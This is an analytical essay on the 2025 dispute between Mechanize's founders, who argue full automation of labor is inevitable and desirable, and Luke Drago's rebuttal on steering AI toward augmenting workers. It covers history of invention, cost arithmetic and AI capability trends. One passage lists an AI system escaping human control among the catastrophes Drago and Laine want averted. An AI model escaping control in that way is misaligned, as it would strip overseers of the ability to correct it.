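# Mechanize's "The future of AI is already written" and the reply that labor replacement can be averted

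## The essay, the reply and their authors

In October 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the three founders of the San Francisco startup Mechanize, published *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that physical constraints and economic incentives will lead to AI that can do virtually every human job, whatever anyone now decides. They welcomed this and wanted to speed it up. Later that month Luke Drago, who had co-founded an AI company with a very different product from Mechanize's, published a section-by-section rebuttal, *Technocalvinism*. He argued that people have steered technology before, that they may still be able to steer AI toward helping workers, and that they will regret it if they don't try.

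### Mechanize and its founders

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil all came from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI capabilities and computing power. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, as Dyos noted in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025). The three launched Mechanize in April 2025 with the stated aim of automating all work, and the announcement drew criticism online.

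Mechanize builds reinforcement-learning environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training uses the score as a reward to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The environment is the setting for the attempt, and Mechanize's environments imitate a workplace. A model might have to add a feature to a program, reorganize existing code or track down a bug. Mechanize does not train models itself. It began with software engineering, and its stated long-term goal is to automate "all valuable work in the economy."

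In May 2026 the company also released GBA Eval, a test that gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. An emulator lets a computer run another machine's software, in this case the Nintendo handheld's games. A Chinese-language profile, ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), mentions the test and reports that the company raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. Its investors include Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

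### Four claims and four counterclaims

The essay opens with a choice between labor-replacing AI, which does a whole job without a human, and augmentative AI, which helps a person complete a task. The distinction depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself. A coding model is augmentative when it suggests the next few lines to a programmer, but labor-replacing when it builds and ships the feature on its own. Full automation means that machines can do virtually every job a human can, more cheaply than the human. Some people might still work under full automation, since the definition covers only ability and cost.

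Barnett and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds a false one. They write that humanity is closer to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers slow but don't stop from reaching the valley floor, than to the ship's captain people like to picture. This outlook is called technological determinism, the view that constraints and incentives, not human choices, determine which technologies people develop and in what order. The founders hedge it somewhat, writing that civilization's course is fixed "to a first approximation" and that humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies in "roughly" the same order.

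Their case has four steps, and Drago answers each one.

| Question | Barnett and colleagues | Drago |
|---|---|---|
| Where do technologies come from? | Each invention needs earlier ones, and people discover this order of dependence (the "tech tree") without designing it. | People invent technologies, and societies with similar means have often invented different things. |
| Can people control the trajectory? | They can delay or regulate a technology that brings quick, overwhelming advantages, but they cannot forgo it. | They can change the order in which technologies arrive in the near term, with large effects. |
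| Is full automation inevitable? | Labor-replacing AI will in the long run outcompete augmentative AI, so someone will build it and it will take over virtually all jobs. | There may be competitive alternatives that keep people in the economy. |
| Is it desirable? | The gains in wealth, medicine and well-being will likely far exceed the costs, so sooner is better. | People without economic value would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines. |

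The first three steps concern what will happen, and the fourth concerns what ought to happen. The founders' argument depends on the fourth step more than their essay's title suggests. They admit that people can delay a technology, and if full automation were inevitable but bad, every year of delay would be worth having. So inevitability alone is no reason to join Mechanize; the reader also has to believe that the result is good.

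Drago deliberately makes his third counterclaim weak. He writes that there "may" be competitive alternatives, and that he cannot guarantee his approach will work any more than Mechanize can guarantee its own. A fair chance is enough for his purposes, but how much effort the attempt deserves depends on how good that chance is, which he does not estimate.

Drago's title comes from John Calvin's doctrine of double predestination, which holds that God decides before a person's birth whether that person will be saved or damned. Technocalvinism is the belief that technology is preordained and its builders therefore blameless. Drago considers this stronger than technological determinism, which he defines as the idea that technology is a central driver of progress. The part about blame is his own reading. Barnett and colleagues never claim to be blameless, and they would hardly need to, since they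 think they are doing good. They come closest when they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it, which could be read as an excuse or just as a forecast about competitors.

### The order of the texts

The exchange began before October 2025. In January, about three months before Mechanize launched, Barnett published an article titled "AGI could drive wages below subsistence level", meaning below what a person needs to stay alive. He used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a technology that can substitute for human workers in all labor tasks. Drago and Rudolf Laine published their essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, later that year but well before autumn. The founders' essay is dated October 6. Later that month, Mechanize published "Life after work", about how people would live once their labor had lost its value. Drago's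 reply came after that.

Much of Drago's positive program comes from *The Intelligence Curse*, which predates Mechanize's essay and so cannot be a response to it. The direct reply could draw on nearly everything the founders had written. A good share of its fourth section, on the stakes of full automation, consists of Barnett's earlier words, quoted against him.

Drago signed *Technocalvinism* alone. It ran as a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists who want to build AI for human flourishing. Drago thanks nineteen people for reviewing drafts, including Laine, the AI researcher David Duvenaud, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Reviewing a draft doesn't imply endorsing it, so the reply's arguments are Drago's, and only the series represents the views of both men.

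### What Drago and Laine want to avert

In the joint series, "avert" refers to something other than the replacement of labor, though it is natural to sum up Drago's side as the belief that people can avert that replacement.

The intelligence curse is Drago and Laine's claim that once AI replaces labor, states and companies lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. Their plan against it has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize. The first part is to avert catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, AI-driven cyberattacks on neglected software that runs physical infrastructure, or an AI system escaping human control. They think this is worth doing for its own sake, but they also have a political reason that connects it to the rest of the plan.

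Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that fear of catastrophe leads people to demand that a single authority control AI. They point to the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a global body with power over which models anyone may train, and to Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal to lock down the labs and run a national project. Their most extreme example is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Whoever ran such a system after AI had replaced labor would control both the direction of technology and the means of production. Drago and Laine doubt that any such authority would give the power back, and they cite the Soviet state, which should have withered away according to Marxist theory but grew stronger under Stalin. They expect these schemes to stay politically impossible until some AI-enabled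 disaster makes them popular.

So they would rather remove the cause of the fear. Their proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for fast-spreading pathogens, using AI to rewrite old and insecure code, and researching alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers give them. Governments would pay for crash programs modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American push for Covid vaccines. These measures are meant to make powerful AI safe to spread widely, so that nobody has a good reason to restrict access to it, though none of them would directly save anybody's job.

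Drago and Laine discuss labor under "diffuse". They want to prolong the period in which people and AI do complementary work for "as long as possible", but they think it will probably end and do not regard augmentation as "an infinitely durable fix". They see no fundamental theoretical barrier to AI completing every task a human can. They expect human economic competitiveness to become "rarer and rarer", with people moving into ownership, delegation and setting goals. Writing in 2025, they thought people had at least a few years. The extra time would let politics catch up and let many more people acquire a stake in the AI economy before their labor stops mattering to it.

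In *Technocalvinism*, Drago makes the slightly bolder claim that augmented humans might stay competitive forever, depending on how fast certain advanced technologies arrive. In a note, he says he leaves this argument to transhumanists, who would merge people with machines or upload their brains. He objects to their program on moral grounds.

The two camps are closer on the distant future than their titles suggest. Barnett and colleagues grant that AI will augment workers in the short run and that societies can delay full automation, though not prevent it. Drago and Laine grant that AI will probably overtake human labor in the end. They still disagree about how long the period before then can last, who will own what at the end of it, and whether prolonging it would help humanity or deprive people of cures and wealth.

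### Commercial interests and the Google deal

Both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago argues that capable AI researchers are scarce and that telling them the outcome is settled is a way to recruit them, since people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. He may or may not be right about the motive, but this does not refute the essay. Mechanize's founders say only that the outcome is fixed, and they think effort changes when it arrives, so hiring engineers is consistent with their view.

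Drago has a stake too. Workshop Labs, the company he co-founded, works on AI models that are each trained on one person's data and act for that person. Such models come first in the reply's list of what talented people should build instead of agents that replace workers, and near the end Drago tells readers that "one of the largest markets in history is up for grabs". Mechanize and Workshop Labs were each founded on the forecast that their founders defend in print. That is a reason to check both arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

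In August 2026 Business Insider, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize then had about 35 employees, according to Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, so the deal was worth more than $40 million per employee and three times the company's valuation that spring. Under the plan, Mechanize would remain a company and keep its technology, while Google would get a non-exclusive license and hire some of the staff to help develop and evaluate Google's models. Both companies declined to comment, ifeng reported, and some of the sources warned that the price and structure could still change.

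In September Business Insider reported that Google had completed the hire, according to Sina's Chinese-language summary, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly went too. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. Sina gave no final price or license terms, so the $1.5 billion is still a figure from the negotiations. Such deals let a large company take on a startup's people and know-how without the antitrust review that a formal merger would bring.

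Google's reported motive was to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. The founders say this kind of competitive pressure drives automation forward. But if Google paid anything like the sum under discussion, it also judged that a few dozen particular people could change how fast it moved. Drago's hopes of steering depend on the scarcity of such people.

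## Whether societies can choose which technologies they develop

Barnett and colleagues use historical cases to support the first two steps of their argument, on the tech tree and on control. People could not build telescopes until they had learned to grind lenses, or light houses with electricity until they could generate it. Drago accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones in this way, but he disagrees with Barnett and colleagues about how much choice this leaves.

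### Simultaneous invention

The founders first cite cases in which different inventors made nearly the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, neither knowing of the other, both made aluminum by running a current through aluminum oxide dissolved in the molten mineral cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The founders also cite the language model GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. From the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, they infer that the computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020.

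"The future of AI is already written" quotes the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Merton's full hypothesis, from a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was stronger. It held that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like solitary achievements.

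Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Mechanize's founders, Barnett and colleagues, keep the first condition but leave out the second, even though a society's priorities influence which problems investigators study. Merton's favorite example of this influence was seventeenth-century England, where the need to find longitude at sea drew scientists, including Newton, to study the motion of the Moon.

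Merton also warned against reading too much into the word "inevitable". Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to solve a hard problem. He thought that if funders tried to avoid duplication by paying only one or two scientists to work on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

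### How often inventions have more than one inventor

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Their list includes Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray. It also includes Gregor Mendel, who presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and the three botanists who rediscovered them in 1900. Scientists made almost no use of Mendel's laws in the years between.

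A list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk per project was about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared database before they publish, so researchers can identify teams that unknowingly worked on the same protein. This happened for 2.9 percent of proteins. Patents gave a much lower figure. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02 percent of the successful applications from a comparable period.

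Clancy then asked how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer dropped it. If a rival has a probability *p* of publishing it in a given year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is (1 − *p*)^20. When *p* is 2 to 3 percent, that chance is 54 to 67 percent, so a typical paper would probably have no replacement for two decades. More people pursue ideas that look important, and if that raises *p* to 10 percent, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12 percent.

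Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, looked only at important inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* he took about 190 of them, dating from 1800 to 1970, from a Wikipedia timeline. He found that people had made more than one plausible effort at 105 of them, and that in 72 cases, or 38 percent, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. The count of 105 is generous because it includes written descriptions of a workable idea, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor that he almost certainly couldn't have built with the materials of his day. But even 38 percent is far above Clancy's rates.

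Labor-replacing AI is a very well-known idea, so these counts support the founders' claim that others would do Mechanize's work in its absence. But they don't show that a society has no say over what its inventors work on. Simultaneous inventors usually draw on the same published science and hope to sell to the same customers, and Merton took multiple discovery as proof that distant scientists respond to the same social and intellectual forces. Héroult would have given the world cheap aluminum without Hall, but perhaps neither man would have pursued it if there had been no demand.

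### Societies that developed apart

Testing whether societies' priorities can differ requires comparing societies that did not share science and markets, and "The future of AI is already written" offers such a comparison. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, the number zero, dyed cotton, currency, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and professional armies. Mechanize concludes that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. It compares this with the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and squid, which evolved separately into much the same design.

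This is the right kind of evidence, but two civilizations are a small sample, and the founders count only the similarities between them.

Drago gives examples of societies that differed in the technologies they developed or kept. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. At Coba, the Maya built an almost straight road more than sixty miles long, though they had no wheeled vehicles. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull them. He adds that the Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Many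 peoples in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed a state, because they coordinated by other means.

Mesoamericans invented the wheel independently, as Mechanize's founders would predict, but they put it on toys and did not use it for transport, which the founders would not predict. Drago infers that either civilizations can choose their priorities or the best technology for a problem doesn't always get invented. The second possibility is enough to explain all his cases, but it does little to support his program, because a society that overlooks the handcart hasn't deliberately directed its technology. The loss of Roman concrete likewise shows that a technology can disappear, but not that anyone chose to give it up.

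Wars have separated scientists in ways that economists can measure. During the First World War, scientists lost timely access to enemy journals, and the share of their citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy summarizes, compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two camps' topics moved further apart each year until the war ended. Something similar happened to mathematics in the Cold War. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up whole fields in Moscow that Americans pursued much less. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it before he found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

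These communities started from the same knowledge and still chose different things to work on, but that does not show they would have developed different major technologies. Clancy notes that the influx of Soviet work after 1990 had no clear large effect on the quality of American mathematics, perhaps because both sides already had the most important ideas. He suggests that communities with different histories would still reach the same central ideas, but not necessarily the same narrower ones. Neither Drago nor the founders has shown whether the choice between labor-replacing and augmentative AI is fixed like the central ideas or can vary like the narrower ones.

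### Attempts to hold technologies back

For their second step, the founders need cases in which people tried to stop a technology and failed. They first deal with one in which people largely succeeded. The United States nearly stopped building new nuclear power plants, but Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to hold back, since coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job about as well for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them in spite of international efforts against proliferation. The founders give three older examples:

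- Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored the printing press, and Protestantism grew anyway.
- Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers carried the designs to Europe and the United States.
- In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for the authorities. Encryption software spread over the internet, and the policy collapsed within five years.

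All three examples are failures to contain something that already existed, so they are weak evidence about whether people can choose what to invent. In the print example, the monarchs wanted to control what people printed, not to do without the technology. The founders also picked only failures. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries after the Silk Road opened, although any foreigner who learned the secret stood to make a fortune. Governments did build the atomic bomb, but they have cut their stockpiles since the Cold War peak, and none has used one in war since 1945.

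The founders can accept all of this, because China did eventually lose its monopoly and they never denied that people can delay a technology. They argue similarly about human cloning, which they admit looks like a real counterexample. They say cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. That is a good reason not to infer much about AI from cloning. Still, people have held back a feasible technology for a generation, and delaying full automation for that long would cover most of a working life.

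### Which technologies, in what order, and when

Barnett and colleagues don't separate three claims: that it is settled which technologies will arrive, roughly in what order, and, for those whose prerequisites exist, roughly when. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least for important inventions over long periods. The claim about timing is weak, even apart from the delays they concede. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter, in a passage reprinted by (Roughly) Daily, suspects that such waits are common, so the two-year wait for GPT-4 may be unusually short.

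The main disagreement is over the order in which technologies are developed, and the tech tree determines less of that order than the founders suggest. An invention has to come after its own prerequisites, but when two inventions share the same prerequisites and neither needs the other, either can come first. As Drago puts it, nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Incentives could still fix the order in such cases, but simultaneous invention isn't evidence that they do. Bell and Gray's race shows that the telephone was ready to be invented in 1876, but it doesn't show whether the telephone had to come before the light bulb.

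Drago builds his program on this gap. Differential technological development means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others, so that safer or more useful ones come first. His main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, so people who worried about the climate put subsidies, capital and talent into alternatives until they could compete. He writes that renewables now match fossil fuels on cost and make up close to half of electricity production. The worldwide share looks closer to a third, but his argument works equally well with that figure.

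The founders might answer that they themselves use energy as an example of a field with substitutes, so people have choices there. But they treat the supply of substitutes as a given, and in energy people deliberately created a competitive one. If augmentative AI could become such a substitute, doing about as well as labor-replacing AI for nearly as little money, then by the founders' own reasoning people would be free to choose it.

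The Apollo program is a weaker example. Drago points out that the technology for a Moon landing didn't exist when the American government set out to build it, outside normal market incentives. He says Mechanize dismisses the program as useless, and he answers that it had strategic value in the contest with the Soviet Union and provided early buyers for integrated circuits. Apollo shows that a state can develop a technology much earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. But nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, which suggests that a technology without a market may not last once the political will to pay for it is gone.

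Drago's last example is the AI industry. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted the product would succeed. Drago concludes that these decisions brought general intelligence decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, and on Potter's evidence somebody else would probably have made similar moves before long. But even five or ten years would be a large effect for a few decisions.

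### Testing "decisive advantage"

Drago also accuses the founders of holding a view that no evidence could refute. They say that nobody can forgo a technology with a decisive advantage. When people do forgo a technology, the founders conclude that its advantage can't have been decisive.

This criticism is only partly fair. Barnett and colleagues name two things that one could measure before knowing the outcome: how good and cheap the best substitute is, and how soon adopters would benefit. Cloning is a poor test by the second measure, since a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up. But they give no threshold or deadline. They could say, for example, that if a technology does the same work as its best substitute at half the cost and repays its adopters within ten years, at least one major power will deploy it within twenty years of its becoming feasible, regardless of the law. Historians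 could sort past cases by cost and payback without looking at what happened next, then count how often the prediction failed. For AI, the prediction would fail if machines could do most jobs at half the human wage and every major power kept them out for twenty years.

The numbers are arbitrary, but some are needed, because without a deadline no delay could disprove the claim that a technology is inevitable. Drago makes this point with the wheel, noting that Mexico City is full of cars today, so a determinist who waits long enough can always claim to have been right.

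### Competition and coordination

The founders argue that competition makes a large advantage so hard to refuse. They write that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues similarly that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology in general, because a country that lags behind is open to attack or coercion.

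Competition would explain why determinism seems more convincing for weapons and industry than for the details of how people live. Rivals punish a country that falls far behind, but they have no reason to punish it for differences that barely weaken it. If so, the founders' conclusion also depends on rivalry. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns had few foreign rivals for more than two centuries and felt little need to match European industry. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan industrialized within a couple of generations.

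However, the strength of competition and the ability of states to restrain each other can both change. Humanity does not coordinate very well at present but could improve, whereas the founders treat the present level of coordination almost as if it were one of their hard physical constraints. A government that can verify its rival's restraint risks less by holding back itself, so better inspection, forecasting and treaties would all weaken the competitive pressure that the founders' argument relies on.

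Another objection is that small causes can have enormous effects. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of five incoming American missiles, judged it to be a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. If one man's judgment can matter that much, a forecast for all of technology looks overconfident. But small accidents seem to matter less in invention than in politics. Someone who invents something important often has a rival close behind, while nobody stood ready to take Petrov's place. The objection is stronger against forecasts of what a technology will do once it exists. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they had thousands of characters to cast, and movable type changed China much less than the printing press changed Europe.

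### Recruiting for the inevitable

Drago thinks the recruiting by Mechanize's founders undercuts their claim that the future is already written, and compares them to Marx and Calvin. Marx called the revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start it, and Calvin kept preaching although he believed in predestination. Marx thought a society could shorten the birth pangs of a stage it could not skip, and the founders can similarly reply that effort changes when automation arrives.

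If Mechanize's engineers speed up labor-replacing AI while augmentative AI develops at its old pace, they will change how long people have augmentative AI before labor-replacing AI arrives, and possibly which matures first. Drago makes a similar point when he describes Mechanize as itself practicing differential technological development, in favor of automation. The founders can still claim that full automation is inevitable and that engineers can hasten it, but they can't also claim that nobody can influence the order in which the technologies arrive. If they insist that the shift is too small to matter, the engineers they hope to hire might reasonably question the purpose of joining.

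## Whether AI that replaces workers must win over AI that assists them

In their third step, Mechanize's founders argue that augmentative AI can't remain a competitive substitute for labor-replacing AI in the long run.

### The competition argument

Barnett and colleagues start from the premise that a machine can in principle perform any task. Even a very good tool takes some of a person's time, while an autonomous system takes none. Companies can manufacture machines much faster than they can find people, so a company that runs on autonomous systems can outgrow one that runs on assisted workers. Barnett and colleagues write that such systems will "likely be far more competitive" and conclude that their creation is inevitable, but a likely advantage doesn't make it inevitable.

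Their example is cleaning rooms. A person using a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm has to be in the room, but a thousand humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with no people there.

Simple arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose a tool takes over most of a job, but a person must still do a share *s* of the original work. Even if the tool's part takes no time, each person can finish at most 1/*s* times as many jobs as before. If *s* is 0.1, output per person can rise at most tenfold. Autonomous systems have no such ceiling, because their output grows with the number of machines.

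But the ceiling doesn't determine which method is cheaper. In an invented example, a cleaner earns $160 a day and cleans 10 rooms by hand. With a tool that does nine-tenths of the work, the same cleaner can clean 100. A robot costs $60 a day and cleans 20 rooms alone.

| Method | Wages per room | Machine cost per room | Cost of failures per room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner by hand | $16.00 | $0 | $0 | $16.00 |
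| Cleaner with tool | $1.60 | $2.00 | $0 | $3.60 |
| Reliable robot | $0 | $3.00 | $0 | $3.00 |
| Robot that ruins one room in 50, at $60 each | $0 | $3.00 | $1.20 | $4.20 |

The reliable robot costs less per room than the cleaner with the tool, but the unreliable one costs more. A reliable robot priced at $100 a day would also cost more, at $5 a room. The tool already saves $14.40 of the original $16 in wages, so removing the cleaner saves only another $1.60. Good augmentation therefore reduces the savings from full automation, as long as wages don't change.

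If cheap cleaning raises demand until there aren't enough cleaners, their pay will rise. At $800 a day, a cleaner using the tool costs $8 a room in wages, and either robot is much cheaper. The founders' argument is therefore most convincing for a fast-growing economy in which labor has become the scarce input.

The example also assumes that the buyer wants only a clean room. A hospital may want a surgeon who is legally answerable, some laws require a licensed person to sign off, and some parents want a human teacher. Better machines don't remove these reasons for employing people, although laws and tastes can change. The founders have shown that there is a strong incentive to build labor-replacing AI, but not when it will become cheaper or that it will do so in virtually every job.

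### Talent and the countermarket

Drago thinks people can influence AI's direction in two ways, one of which is through the choices of top researchers. He argues that spending more doesn't yet reliably produce better AI because few people can advance the field. Meta, he writes, offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to add a reported half billion after the researcher refused. Drago thinks that if enough of these people chose to build AI that assists workers, the field would shift in that direction.

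Google's reported deal for Mechanize's staff fits this premise but also shows a weakness in the plan, since companies that expect large profits from automation can outbid those that don't.

AI may also be making researchers less scarce. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge results, but the company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

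METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the same trend at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is about right, a lab that lost some of its researchers would slow down less than it would have in 2025.

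Drago also relies on what he calls the countermarket, in which workers threatened by automation will pay for tools that keep them employable, much as fast food helps to sell the weight-loss drug Ozempic. He adds that there are more individuals who want augmentation than enterprises that want automation, and that consumer companies get feedback faster because enterprises prefer slow, predictable product cycles.

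The Ozempic comparison leaves out the employer. The drug works for a patient regardless of what McDonald's does, but a worker's tool saves her job only if employing her with the tool is better value than using the autonomous system. Fear of losing her job makes her willing to pay more for the tool or accept a lower wage, but it doesn't make her more productive with it. Still, the countermarket could weaken the incentive to automate. Drago and Laine note in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI companies have less reason to master a task that people already do well and cheaply.

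Drago also warns that the market for augmentation could disappear. If automation destroys ordinary consumers' incomes, they can no longer pay for augmentation, and it could end up like nuclear power, feasible but too expensive compared with the alternatives. He concludes that work on augmentation has to start before mass automation.

### Learning curves

Drago's hope that augmentative AI could catch up on cost depends on the learning curve, the tendency of a technology to get cheaper as people make more of it. The usual formula is

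C(n) = C(1) · n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b measures how fast the cost falls. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 percent, b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the initial output, the cost is 0.8^10, about 11 percent of what it was. Solar panels became competitive in this way.

Labor-replacing AI has a learning curve too, so Drago's argument requires the cost of augmentative AI to fall faster. Suppose both start at the same cost, and each doubling of cumulative use cuts that cost by 20 percent. If augmentative AI has four times the cumulative use, it would be two doublings ahead and 36 percent cheaper.

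That lead would be useful, but the analogy with solar power is flawed because making more solar panels doesn't make coal cheaper, whereas a coding assistant and a coding agent often run on the same underlying model. A programmer who pays for the assistant helps fund the model that may later do her job. The learning curve also lowers the price of the tool but not her wage. In the cleaning example, even with a free tool, cleaning a room would still cost $1.60, and a reliable robot could eventually cost less.

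### Three technical routes

Drago's alternatives to agents that replace workers are personal models like those his company works on, models and computing power that small groups can own, and powerful AI for narrow problems.

The case for personal models rests on tacit knowledge, the things a person knows from experience and has never written down. *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets beat central planners because useful knowledge is scattered among many people. For example, a resident might keep hearing from neighbors that they want a coffee shop, while a corporation might miss that demand. A model trained on the resident's knowledge could act on the demand and earn the resident money.

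But once the model has learned what its owner knows, it may be able to work without her help. Drago and Laine themselves expect personal AI to move from a tool people use toward an agent they delegate to. It would then be labor-replacing AI owned by the worker. This could protect her income, provided that she, not her employer, owns the data, but it wouldn't keep her working.

Decentralization also concerns ownership. Drago lists distributed training, local computing, open-source models and new ways for small firms to raise capital. *The Intelligence Curse* describes a hypothetical system that costs $20,000 a year and can mostly do a skilled job. An employer could afford to replace a worker with it, but few workers could afford to rent it themselves. Cheap open models would narrow that gap, but employers could also use them to replace workers.

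Narrow AI is the approach most likely to keep people working. Drago's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which is far better than any person at that one task but leaves biologists to decide what to do with its predictions. He hopes many such tools could together cure diseases and bring explosive growth. However, a general agent can use AlphaFold as easily as a biologist can, so narrow tools keep people employed only while people are better than agents at choosing problems and using the answers.

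Drago and Laine admit in the series that there are reasons to expect agents to win in the long run, so they offer augmentation only as a way to buy time.

### Task length and judgment

In 2025, Drago and Laine offered two pieces of evidence that useful augmentation would last for years. The first was that the fastest-growing AI startup was Cursor, whose coding tool left the programmer in charge. This showed that people would pay for augmentation, but not how long they would keep paying for it. The second was METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which they thought implied that AI would take almost seven more years to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability.

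To measure this, METR estimates how long human experts take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 80 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts an 80 percent chance of success. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs.

The best 80 percent horizon before August 2025 was 20 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's original trend had horizons doubling about every seven months. Drago and Laine seem to count every hour in a month, about 730 in total. Going from 20 minutes to a working month of 170 hours would take nine doublings, or a little over five years on METR's original trend.

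Progress since then has been much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, nine doublings take about 32 months. Even Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed too low. In January 2026 she predicted a 50 percent horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that the estimate for the best model had risen from five hours to twelve by early March.

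The long horizons are rough estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

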